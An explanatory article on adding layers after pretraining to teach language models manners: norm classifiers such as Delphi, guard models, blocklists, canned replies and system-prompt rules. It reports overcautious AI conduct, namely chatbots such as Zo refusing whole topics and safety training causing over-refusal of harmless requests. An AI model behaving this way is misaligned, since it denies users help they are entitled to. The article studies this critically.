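# Teaching language models social norms and manners with layers added after pretraining

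## Why a language model needs correcting after pretraining

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In pretraining, developers fit a neural network to an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues rude text as fluently as polite text. To turn it into a usable chatbot, developers add further training, instructions and filters that get it to answer questions, decline some of them and stay civil. Part of this work concerns social norms and manners, and researchers have proposed many methods for it, from a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it to further training on examples of good conduct.

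### What prediction learns

During pretraining, a language model is given a stretch of text and assigns each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the one that actually followed. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.61 when *p* is 0.01. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss across the whole body of text.

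The pretraining loss doesn't measure whether text is polite or acceptable. If the next line of a forum thread is a sneer, predicting the sneer lowers the loss. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) describe the consequences for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained largely on web pages. Web text comes from many groups with different norms, and some of it is by trolls who break norms on purpose. Fiction also depicts villains. A model that reproduces the patterns in this text will sometimes produce rude or racist remarks and descriptions of murder.

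*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) sampled text from five pretrained models, with no prompt beyond the marker that opens a text, and scored its toxicity from 0 to 1. All five could produce text scoring above 0.5 within 100 samples, and most could pass 0.9 within 1,000. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than GPT-2 but was about as toxic, perhaps because its developers had designed its data to resemble GPT-2's. A model set to write in the style of Wikipedia was markedly less toxic.

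Toxicity also depends on the prompt. *GLaM* (2021), the paper on a Google model of that name, used 10,000 prompts and generated 25 continuations for each. It scored them with the Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely readers are to find a text "rude, disrespectful" or unpleasant enough to make them leave the conversation. The toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompts. Even so, a mild prompt was very likely to produce at least one continuation that, by the service's estimate, most reviewers would call toxic. All of these models are old and were tested before any correction. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) still argues that language models need purpose-built detoxification, though it also introduces its own method.

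The same copying also picks up good conduct. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) examined BERT, a Google model, and found that the norms implicit in its training text "agree well with human judgements". Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues make a similar point in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), using an old puzzle about a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. Researchers once expected such common sense to be very hard to specify, but Leibo and colleagues argue that a language model has already absorbed it, so a designer can tell the model to behave as a human janitor would. If they are right, the problem with a base model is mostly in selecting among behaviors it has already learned. It can produce both tactful and rude replies, and pretraining makes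 one more likely than the other only according to how often each appears in similar text.

### Norms, manners and harm

A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct in a given situation, backed by approval or disapproval. Leibo and colleagues define the term more precisely. A convention is a behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A sanction is any utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval, even a nervous laugh. Picking option *a* over option *a′* in context *c* is normative when at least one convention, widely held among strangers, is to approve of picking *a* or disapprove of picking *a′*. The theory treats what families and friends consider fitting separately, because it grows out of their particular history.

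In this definition, whether a behaviour is acceptable depends heavily on the context *c*. Swearing is acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a kindergarten assistant. A man may make a critical joke about his own father, but a listener who agrees too heartily breaks a norm, even though both have said much the same thing. Norms are also arbitrary, because people could have settled on others. Nobody could work out from first principles what colour to wear to a funeral, and no individual can change the answer alone. A model therefore has to get its norms from some record of what people approve and disapprove of, and a designer has to decide whose approval counts.

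Leibo and colleagues also separate explicit norms, which people can state as rules in a standard form (their examples are laws and proverbs), from implicit norms, which people recognise but cannot state precisely. In many countries, for example, everyone agrees that leaving no tip is wrong, but no rule fixes the right amount, which varies with the restaurant, the service and the place. The two kinds can conflict, as on a road where the speed limit is 65 miles an hour but everybody drives at 75.

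Their account of explicit and implicit norms matters for machines because it models a person as something like a language model completing patterns. An explicit norm is like text the network reads and continues from, while an implicit norm is already part of the network. In software, the explicit norms would be rules written in the prompt, and the implicit ones would be in the weights. This extends a theory of human conduct, and no experiment on chatbots supports it, but it suggests that a list of rules would leave out the implicit norms.

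Manners are the small part of social norms that governs how something is said or done towards another person, including tact, politeness and deference. Peng and colleagues hold that all toxic language breaks norms, that plenty of norm-breaking text is not toxic, and that neither category is the same as immoral text. A reply can be legal, accurate and free of slurs and still be ill-mannered.

Teaching manners differs from preventing serious harm, the subject of most writing on AI safety. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous in a single message, and refusing to give them is a good remedy. Failures of manners tend to be smaller and to add up. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe conversations that go wrong gradually, as a system accumulates small norm violations or slides into a role that does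 not suit it. A fixed rule against encouraging self-harm can still allow reassurance that misreads the user's mood. Refusal does not solve this problem, because declining to help someone for fear of being tactless would be ruder than a tactless reply.

### One message, three replies

Suppose that a user writes: "My father died last week. How do I cancel his phone contract?"

A curt reply might run: "Call the provider's customer service line. You will need the account number and a death certificate."

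A preachy reply would be: "Grief is a natural process, and it is important to be kind to yourself. Everyone mourns differently. Please consider talking to a counsellor or a trusted friend before you take on practical tasks, and remember that people matter more than paperwork."

A tactful reply would be, "I'm sorry about your father. You can call his provider and ask whether it has a bereavement team. They will probably want his number and a copy of the death certificate. If there are voicemails you'd like to keep, you'll need to save them before the line closes."

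The curt reply is useful, and a toxicity score would be unlikely to catch its fault, which is that it offers no condolence. The preachy reply is all polite vocabulary, so a check that counted sympathetic phrases would rank it first, but it lectures a stranger and never mentions the contract. As with the tip, no rule sets the exact amount of condolence, but offering none is wrong and five sentences are too many. Context could also make the curt reply the good one, for example if a clerk who closes dead customers' accounts for a living had asked for the procedure.

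A chatbot often has no way to determine which of these people is writing. Leibo and colleagues point out that it lacks the user's identity and purpose unless someone supplies them. Without that information, they argue, the blandest possible language is safest, which is why chatbots so often sound like corporate helplines. Preachy replies seem to come from similar caution, as a correction for rudeness that went too far.

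### Where a correction can be attached

An added layer is any component or training stage that developers add to a base model to correct its behavior. They can put it in one of four places, ranging from the input text to the network that produces the reply.

The easiest place to correct a model's behaviour is the prompt. An operator writes instructions that appear before the user's message, for instance to acknowledge bad news before answering, and they influence the reply because the model continues from that text. Ramnauth and colleagues note that small changes in wording or order can produce a different kind of reply, that behaviour can drift over many turns, and that a prompt cannot guarantee the model will follow it. Prompting may have almost no effect on base models. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that a safety instruction did not help GPT-2 XL; among three later models of about seven billion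 parameters, it helped one slightly and failed on the other two. Those models are small by present standards, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots trained to follow instructions. Leibo and colleagues expect much more from the prompt. They would use it to supply missing context, such as the user's region, the kind of app and the day's news, and they think modern systems could use this context without any change to the weights.

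Another way to correct a model is to steer it before it picks each word, either by raising the probabilities of some words and lowering those of others, or by changing the internal activations that produce those probabilities. But whether a statement is polite rarely depends on a single word. Peng and colleagues give the example of a speaker who quotes an insult to condemn it. Judging word by word gets this case wrong because the right judgement depends on the whole sentence, or on several sentences.

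A classifier or a second model can avoid that problem by examining the complete reply before the user sees it, then passing, blocking, replacing or rewriting it. This adds delay, and the check depends on the accuracy of the checker, which is usually a trained model that makes errors of its own.

The remaining place to make corrections is the weights, where the two most common methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). SFT continues the next-word training on a much smaller set of chosen example replies, so the model comes to write more like them. The loss can stay the same as in pretraining. In RLHF, people first say which of several replies they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those preferences so that it gives any reply a score for how much people would like it. They then train the language model towards replies that score highly.

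Leibo and colleagues argue that RLHF is closer to product design than to a measurement of what people in general find polite. The company chooses the raters and writes their instructions, and raters who follow a detailed rubric are more like a jury applying the law than citizens casting votes. On this view, the helpline voice comes partly from those written instructions.

Much of the dispute over added layers is about whether the weights change. Outside layers, such as prompts, filters and rewriting models, leave the weights unchanged. Steering is also an outside layer, even when it changes the model's activations, because the model is the same as before once the steering stops. Inside layers, such as SFT and RLHF, change the weights. The same component can be used in either kind of layer. Peng and colleagues took a classifier of norm-breaking text, which could have worked as a filter, and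 used its output to penalise GPT-2 during training.

Developers can inspect an outside layer, update it quickly and move it to another model. But the model underneath still produces the curt draft every time, so the correction depends on the layer detecting the problem. An inside layer makes the curt draft less likely and needs no checker at the moment of use, but it is less precise. Nobody can read the new rule off the weights, and Ramnauth and colleagues stress that the assurance it offers is statistical, since the training examples cover only a small sample of possible conversations. They add that when this kind of training lowers risk, it often also causes over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests.

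Some writers doubt that a layer added inside the model goes very deep. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) applies Freud's model of the mind to language models. It compares the pretrained network to the id and describes RLHF as a "partial and fragile" superego, a relatively thin layer of regulation on top. This is an analogy with no measurements behind it, but experiments can test whether the layer is shallow.

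### A short history of the proposal

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) described a "safety layer" for conversational models. Meta later released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public with an added safety classifier, which *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) calls a "second line of defense". In 2021, OpenAI introduced PALMS, a method for fine-tuning a model on a small curated set of answers.

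In the same years, researchers began giving these methods psychological names. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) gave agents in text-based games an "artificial conscience". *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) interpreted the existing human feedback training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, as a superego imposed on an id. Working superego agents appeared in *The Drama Machine* (2024), which simulates fictional characters, and in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025). In May 2026, Ramnauth and colleagues published the Grounded Observer, which supervises a model during a conversation.

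## Classifiers that judge whether a reply breaks a norm

Most added layers, whether they filter replies or retrain the model, rely on a norm classifier. This is a model that estimates whether a text breaks a norm, sometimes using its context.

### From people's judgements to a threshold

To build a norm classifier, developers collect situations or messages, ask people to judge them, train a model to predict the judgements, and choose a threshold. Training usually starts from a pretrained language model and uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. If *s* describes a situation and *j* is the judgement a person gave, training lowers the average of −log *p*(*j* | *s*), so the model learns to give high probability to the annotators' judgements. The trained model gives each new text a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the system treats any text scoring above the threshold as a violation.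 A lower threshold catches more rude replies but also flags more acceptable ones.

Researchers usually report a classifier's performance with two fractions. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either is low. An acceptable text that the classifier flags is a false positive.

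Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) carried out the first two steps, collecting situations and judgements, in *Social Chemistry 101*. They took 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums about confessions and personal conflicts, a collection of short stories, and the Dear Abby advice column. They asked crowd workers to write one to five rules of thumb for each situation, as if explaining the basics of acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Each rule had to combine a judgement with an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The workers wrote 292,000 rules, about 260,000 of them unique.

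The same situation often prompted rules that supported different judgments. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules included that it is unacceptable to injure a person, that people should not steal, and that it is OK to want revenge. A classifier that gives a single verdict has to reduce these rules to one number.

Workers also labelled the rules along 12 dimensions, including which person in the situation a rule applied to, how many people would probably agree with it, whether the action was legal, and how much cultural pressure people would feel to do it or avoid it. Forbes and colleagues found that workers rated some actions as morally neutral but under strong cultural pressure, and others as morally good or bad but up to the individual. Much of manners, such as the colour a mourner wears to a funeral, presumably belongs in the first group.

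Forbes and colleagues then trained language models to write rules for situations they had not seen. The models could produce relevant rules, but when people checked whether the rules fitted the requested attributes, scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.91 depending on the attribute. The project covers only the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America, so anything trained on its data has the same limit.

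### Delphi and its critics

The best-known model trained on this material is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. The original paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), describes Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets. About 1.5 million of them come from *Social Chemistry 101*. A user typed in an action, and Delphi classified it as good, bad or discretionary and added a short phrase such as "it's rude".

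Four years later, the team published a fuller evaluation, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Delphi matched crowd workers on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on the same collection, with the same style of question and answer. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, so part of the original gap was probably due to unfamiliarity with the task. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data, which fits the idea that pretraining had already supplied much of the knowledge and that training on the judgements mainly taught the model how to report it.

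Delphi's verdicts also changed with small changes in context. It classified killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, but not killing one to please a child, and it labeled throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added context to a simple action. Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as people's, but the size of the shift matched only 74.5% of the time.

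The public soon found inputs that Delphi handled badly. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from the website, and that Delphi rated spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the site had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms before asking anything.

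In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that better accuracy would not fix the underlying problem. Some of their criticisms concern the data. Delphi's answers mix several kinds of advice. Its answer that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad" is health advice, while its answer that Mormons should not drink coffee is religious advice. The situations are fragments with almost no context. Where the source datasets recorded who the annotators were, most were white and American, so a perfect model of *p*(*j* | *s*) would at best reproduce a poll of that population at the time the data was collected.

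Talat and colleagues mainly argue that averaging people's moral opinions does not show what is right. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight comes close because the ox has a true weight, but they deny that morality works this way. A majority in parts of Europe holds anti-Roma views, and averaging would present that prejudice as the correct answer. People change such views by arguing about them, which they cannot do with an average. Talat and colleagues also reject the defence that Delphi only describes opinion, since calling an action bad tells people not to do it.

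Jiang and colleagues answer some of these objections. They included both moral norms and social conventions on purpose because, following recent moral psychology, they hold that no coherent line separates the two. To defend learning from many people's judgements, they cite the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for common patterns in people's verdicts on particular cases. Rawls later added that general principles of justice must be able to correct those patterns, and Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi needs the same correction.

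To measure Delphi's prejudice, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. The rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so some of the original rejections may describe an unfair world rather than endorse it. The team then collected corrections to Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the public website and retrained the model, which lowered the two rates to 0.7% and 0.1%. In a separate experiment, they combined Delphi with ten written moral principles and a program that looks for contradictions among the verdicts. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on hostile questions from the website but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

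These repairs reduce bias, but they don't answer the objection about prescription. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on daily conduct, yet they used it to choose among candidate sentences while another model wrote stories. Its predictions of what annotators would approve of therefore determined what the reader saw. Any classifier inside an added layer has the same effect, whatever its developers intend.

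The argument about averages is weaker for manners than for ethics. A social norm consists of widely held approval and disapproval, so asking people is a sensible way to find out whether something is rude. A majority can be wrong about whether discrimination is just, but it is hard to see how nearly everyone in a community could be wrong about which greeting is polite there. The remaining criticism is that a poll has to ask the right community and include enough context.

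### The same words from a different person

Delphi mostly lacked information about who was speaking to whom. *Your spouse needs professional help* (Jurgens, Seth and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset covering 49 relationships, among them siblings, rivals, a boss speaking to a subordinate and a doctor speaking to a patient. Annotators first decided whether someone in a given relationship might plausibly send a message. If so, they judged whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable. "You need to get out more" was fine from a friend or a parent but inappropriate from a complete stranger. The dataset has 12,236 judgements of 5,299 messages, which the researchers chose because they expected each message's appropriateness to vary with the relationship.

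The researchers trained several models to predict the judgements. The best, a version of Google's Flan-T5, had a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.70. A much smaller model reached an F1 of 0.66. The Perspective API, which ignores the relationship, caught fewer than one in ten of the inappropriate messages, so its F1 was only 0.16, compared with 0.40 for random guessing. The API wasn't trained on this task, so the gap can't be attributed to context alone, but it does show that most of these offences contain nothing that looks toxic.

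The model made the most errors on relationships with the loosest norms, such as those between friends or siblings, where an insult may be affectionate. It did better with bosses, students and doctors, whose conversations stick to fewer topics. Similarly, when Jurgens and colleagues left a whole category of relationships out of training, the model did not generalize to family or social relationships but did well on workplace and professional ones. They suspect that it had mostly learned which topics suit which relationship. This is a problem for using such a classifier on a chatbot, because none of the 49 relationships is between a user and a machine.

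To estimate how much ordinary conversation depends on the relationship between the speakers, they ran the model on 47,801 lines of film dialogue. About 19% of the lines that were acceptable as spoken would have been inappropriate in another relationship. This figure is the model's estimate, and the true share may be lower because the model tends to flag acceptable messages as inappropriate. Film dialogue also differs somewhat from ordinary conversation.

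### Guard models

The classifiers that companies now attach to chatbots are called guard models or guardrail models. A guard model classifies a user's message, a reply or both as safe or unsafe, and may also name the category of the problem. Many use a fixed list of categories. One template from NVIDIA lists 23, from violence to malware. Harassment and profanity are the closest to manners, but the curt answer to the bereaved user in the previous section would match none of the specific categories.

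Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares many of these systems. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, made the benchmark with NVIDIA and included several NVIDIA models, but says it did the analysis independently. It gave each model the same 7,232 user prompts from three public datasets. One dataset, XSTest, includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, which test for over-flagging. Some guards caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, while others did less of both. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard is best and advises consumer chat products to favour letting acceptable text through, even if they miss some bad cases. Because it tested only users' prompts, not replies, its rankings are poor evidence about which guard would detect rude replies from a chatbot.

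A fixed list also cannot cover rules specific to one company. Newer guards therefore read a written policy each time they run, so an operator can change what counts as a violation by editing the text. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on DynaBench, a set of conversations with custom rules. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has fixed categories, found 2.25% of the violations and had an F1 of 4.40 out of 100. DynaGuard-8B, which reads the policy, found 69% and had an F1 of 77.31.

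DynaGuard's score may be inflated. *LPG* (2026), the paper on a competing guard, notes that DynaGuard was trained on DynaBench data and has probably adapted to its wording. Feng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter guard shows a similar pattern. On their own test set, it judged 89.3% of cases correctly, against 67.3% for the DynaGuard of the same size. On DynaBench, DynaGuard led by 74.2% to 71.8%. A developer with a new policy should probably expect accuracy closer to a guard's result on the unfamiliar benchmark.

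DynaBench has rules such as "Never use emojis" and "Thank the customer when signing off". Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), who want to test safety policies, criticise it in *SafePyramid* because they consider such rules plain instruction-following. The same rules make DynaBench one of the more relevant benchmarks for manners.

SafePyramid is a harder test. It pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies, and the guard has to name every rule that the conversation breaks. At the first level, each rule stands alone. At the second, some rules create exceptions to others or apply only under certain conditions. At the third, the policy uses invented concepts, so a model cannot rely on prior knowledge about safety. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten general-purpose models and five guards tested, found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels. One missed rule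 makes the whole answer wrong, so a filter that only needs a yes or no would do better. The drop between the first two levels still matters for manners, because they have many exceptions. For example, the rule "acknowledge bad news before answering, unless the user handles such cases for a living" belongs at the second level.

Reading a policy carefully also takes time. *LPG* found that accurate guards that reason in text before answering took three to four times as long as those that don't. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* has an optional reasoning mode that improves results on complex or unfamiliar policies but slows the guard. *Jev-Guard* (2026) avoids long reasoning by arranging the policies in a tree. The model finds the branch that applies, then judges the text against only the policies on that branch. Its developers report 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 cases, with a mean delay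 of 58 milliseconds for a judgement and 240 for the whole procedure. Few users would notice a quarter of a second before a reply begins. However, Artificial Analysis notes that a check on the output may force the system to hold text back until the guard has read it, so the user also waits for that text to be generated.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard with a strong F1 in English may do much worse in languages it wasn't trained on, so its developers test on about 29,000 prompts and replies in 17 languages. Collecting judgements in every language would be expensive. *CREST* (2025) describes a cheaper method that groups 100 languages, translates the training data into 13 well-resourced languages, and relies on the similarity within each group to cover the rest.

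Translation is a reasonable approach for threats or weapons instructions, which are dangerous in any language, but it works less well for manners. The data behind both HaloGuard and its 17-language test began as English text. A guard can do well on such a test by recognising English speakers' norms in Polish or Hindi text, even if it misses what speakers of those languages find rude.

### Why most flags can be wrong

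Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies and 1% of them, or 100, are rude. A classifier that catches 90% of the rude replies and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 will flag 90 rude replies and 495 acceptable ones. Only about 15% of those 585 flags are correct.

In general, if a share *b* of replies is rude, the classifier catches a share *r* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

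precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is small, the second term makes up most of the denominator unless *f* is also very small. To make half of the flags correct in this example, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9% without catching fewer rude replies.

The same arithmetic makes benchmark scores hard to transfer. The table shows the classifier from the example, with *r* at 90% and *f* at 5%, applied to collections with different shares of violations.

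| Share of texts that are violations | Share of flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 7% | 58% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 |

The classifier is the same in every row. Test sets often contain a far higher share of violations than real traffic does, because researchers want enough of them to measure. In XSTest, 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. ToxicChat consists of real messages to a public chatbot, and about 7% of them are toxic.

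The relationship classifier is an extreme case. Roughly four in ten of its test messages were inappropriate, and its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable ones. At the same error rates, if only 1% of messages were inappropriate, about 3% of its flags would be correct. That forecast is too pessimistic because Jurgens and colleagues deliberately picked difficult messages, and the classifier would make fewer errors on ordinary ones. But with an F1 of 0.70 on their data, it is far from reliable enough to run unsupervised on everything a chatbot writes.

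The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged replies. Sending all 585 to a slower, more careful check is a small burden, but replacing them all with refusals would spoil 495 good replies to prevent 90 rude ones. The developer can also raise the threshold and accept more misses, which is often sensible for manners because a single tactless reply rarely does great harm.

### Whose norm it is

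The calculation above assumes that everyone agrees which 100 replies are rude, but people disagree, partly because norms differ between cultures. Delphi correctly labeled a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam. However, it also labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean, because it defaulted to the norms of its mostly American annotators.

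Two later projects deal with cultural context. *NormBank* (2023), by Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, contains 155,000 norms, each tied to a setting, the roles of the people in it, their attributes and sometimes the country. Changing one of these details can reverse the judgement. *NormAd* (2024), by Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, tests whether language models can use such details. It contains about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and the model has to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. Even when the prompt stated the relevant norm, the best models got fewer than 82% right, while people got over 95%. Given only the country and an abstract value, the models got fewer than 60% right. They also did better on English-speaking cultures than on those of the Global South. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

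Differences within one country can do as much damage. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that annotators of several widely used datasets had labelled tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on the data learned the association and were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in this dialect. If the classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable texts in one dialect instead of 5%, its false alarms in that dialect would double to 990 per 10,000 texts, and only 8% of its flags would be right. This would affect users whose own messages go through the guard and users whose chatbot answers them in their dialect.

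Some apparent disagreement about norms is really about what a message means. When two of Jurgens and colleagues' annotators rated the same messages separately, their agreement on appropriateness was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After they discussed what each message meant and revised their ratings, agreement rose to 0.92. But the two had already held sessions to settle on common standards, and all five annotators on the project were also among its authors. Strangers from different countries might understand a message in the same way and still disagree about whether it is rude.

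One way to address these problems is to give the classifier or the annotator more context. Sap and colleagues found that annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so some of the bias can be removed before training begins. The relationship study suggests that context also helps when the classifier is in use, but NormAd shows that models often fail to apply the context they are given.

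Another answer is to predict each annotator's judgement separately, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran did with a single model in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022). Across seven classification tasks, it did as well as or better than models trained on the majority label, and its uncertainty better reflected where annotators disagreed. A developer could use the same idea to see when one group finds a reply rude and another doesn't. But the system still has to send the reply or hold it back, and as Talat and colleagues object, a varied set of opinions is useful for describing a population but doesn't settle which opinion the system should follow.

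Guards that read a policy leave that decision to the operator. A hospital in Osaka and a gaming forum in Texas could use the same guard with different rules. Anyone could read those rules and object to them, which is impossible with an average of crowd judgements. This seems the most promising of the answers, and it partly addresses the complaint that nobody can contest a learned norm. It still depends on people being able to write down their manners, including the exceptions, and on the guard being able to follow those exceptions. GPT-5.5 did so without error in only about a third of SafePyramid's cases.

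## Filters and written rules around an unchanged model

A norm classifier only produces a score, so another mechanism has to act on it. Developers have built many such mechanisms around models whose weights they don't change. The simplest is a list of forbidden words, which doesn't need a classifier. The most elaborate is a supervising program that checks every draft against several written rules and can make the model try again.

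### Blocklists

A blocklist is a list of words and phrases that a chatbot may not use. The software either discards any reply that contains one or prevents the model from choosing them as it writes. Filtering this way takes almost no time, anyone can read the list, and the listed words never reach the user.

Most offensive replies contain no word on a blocklist. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Jing Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tested two blocklists on a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Without a blocklist, a classifier flagged 10.0% of the chatbot's replies to Reddit threads as offensive, but only 1.7% of replies contained a word from a standard list. The classifier still flagged 9.1% of replies with one list in use and 7.9% with the other. In another test, a user wrote that he went to the park to take people's things when they weren't looking, and the chatbot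 answered that this sounded like a lot of fun. A blocklist can't catch that reply, because it is offensive only as a response to the user's message.

Blocklists also stop harmless text. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because it was posting racist and sexist tweets. Its successor, Zo, seemed to avoid this by refusing to discuss whole subjects when certain words came up. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin tested Zo for the news site Quartz in 2018. When she told it that she sometimes got bullied, it replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she said she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. The mechanism was meant to prevent offence, but it made Zo rude specifically to users who mentioned particular groups.

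A longer list of banned words catches more offensive replies but also blocks more acceptable ones. An operator who banned "died" and "death" to keep conversations cheerful would block most of the tactful answers to a bereaved user.

### Canned replies and changes of subject

A filter that blocks a reply has to replace it with something, often a canned reply that the developers wrote in advance. Xu and colleagues used two kinds. One apologised for not knowing what to say and thanked the user for sharing. The other offered to change the subject and suggested a topic chosen at random from 1,087 that the researchers considered safe, including Cheetos, Piccadilly Circus and the singer Gary Numan. The software added the canned reply to the conversation history so that the model could respond sensibly to whatever the user wrote next.

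To compare the two, the researchers trained versions of the chatbot to produce each kind of reply when a conversation turned offensive. Crowd workers then read pairs of conversations, one with the altered chatbot and one with the original, and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to at length. They preferred the apologetic version in 40% of comparisons, significantly less than half. The version that switched to a random topic, which at least gives the user something to talk about, won 46% of its comparisons, not significantly different from half.

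*Recipes for Safety* reviews earlier experiments that led to different conclusions about how a chatbot should answer abuse. In one, users preferred apologetic, emotional replies to evasion or a counter-attack. In another, evasive replies that used the user's name did more to prevent further abuse than empathetic ones. In a third, the most appropriate reply depended on the type of offence, which a single canned sentence can't take into account.

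A canned reply does the most damage when the filter triggers by mistake. Suppose a topic filter misclassifies "My father died last week" as a request for medical advice. The user then gets an invitation to talk about Cheetos, when even the curt answer about account numbers would have been kinder.

### Rules in the system prompt

Rules in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, can express conditions that a blocklist cannot. However, nothing enforces them, and their influence may fade as the conversation gets longer.

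Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024), in *More than Chit-Chat*, measured this fading. Three volunteers held 150 text conversations with GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. A one-sentence system prompt told the model that it was a friendly companion who engages in casual small talk. Two raters scored the messages on five-point scales without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

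The models scored 4.55 for wordiness and the volunteers 1.23. For specificity, which people usually avoid in small talk, the models scored 4.54 and the volunteers 1.66. The models' messages were much less coherent than the volunteers', though about the same in tone. The models' wordiness and specificity rose by about 0.1 points with each further message in a conversation, and their coherence fell by about as much.

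The volunteers often experienced these faults as bad manners. One felt "reprimanded for conveying an opinion" after a model answered a casual remark about phones with information. Others said the model asked too many questions at once, or closed the conversation by offering further help. When a volunteer mentioned stress at work, a model kept asking about it and made the mood worse.

The experiment shows that a vague instruction is weak, but it provides little evidence about a detailed one, because the prompt didn't include instructions to keep replies short or general. The models are also old, and newer ones probably follow instructions much better. Rules with exceptions may still be difficult for them, as they were for GPT-5.5 in SafePyramid. That benchmark tests whether a model can spot violations in someone else's conversation, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model follows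 rules itself. But a model that misjudges when an exception applies is unlikely to follow the rule reliably.

### Programmable dialogue rules

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit released in 2023, takes some decisions away from the language model. Developers use its own language, Colang, to write out how parts of a conversation should go. They list a few example messages for an intent, such as "user reports a death", and then write the next steps, such as offering condolences and then answering the question. When a message arrives, the toolkit matches it to an intent, looks up the next step, and either sends a prepared sentence or has the language model write one. Developers can also add checks to the input and output, for example to find personal information or unsupported claims.

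These rules are more dependable than the same instructions in a prompt because ordinary software decides which step comes next. Their weak point is matching messages to rules. For example, "My father died last week. How do I cancel his phone contract?" fits both "user reports a death" and "user wants to cancel". If the toolkit selects the second, it will follow the cancellation steps and leave out the condolence. Conversations also take turns that no developer foresaw, and the language model then has to respond without a rule.

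In their 2026 paper on the Grounded Observer, Ramnauth and colleagues add that such toolkits mostly check one input or output at a time, so they can miss a conversation that deteriorates gradually. They describe current industry practice as a stack of these measures, in which companies screen the user's message, route it to a suitable mode, constrain the output's format, check the reply, and keep attacking their own system to find gaps. The stack catches more than any single measure would, but the evidence that it works still comes from testing.

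### The 2020 comparison of a separate layer with built-in safety

*Recipes for Safety* is still useful because it compared a removable layer with several ways of building good conduct into the model itself. It started with BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit and then on smaller sets of conversations by crowd workers.

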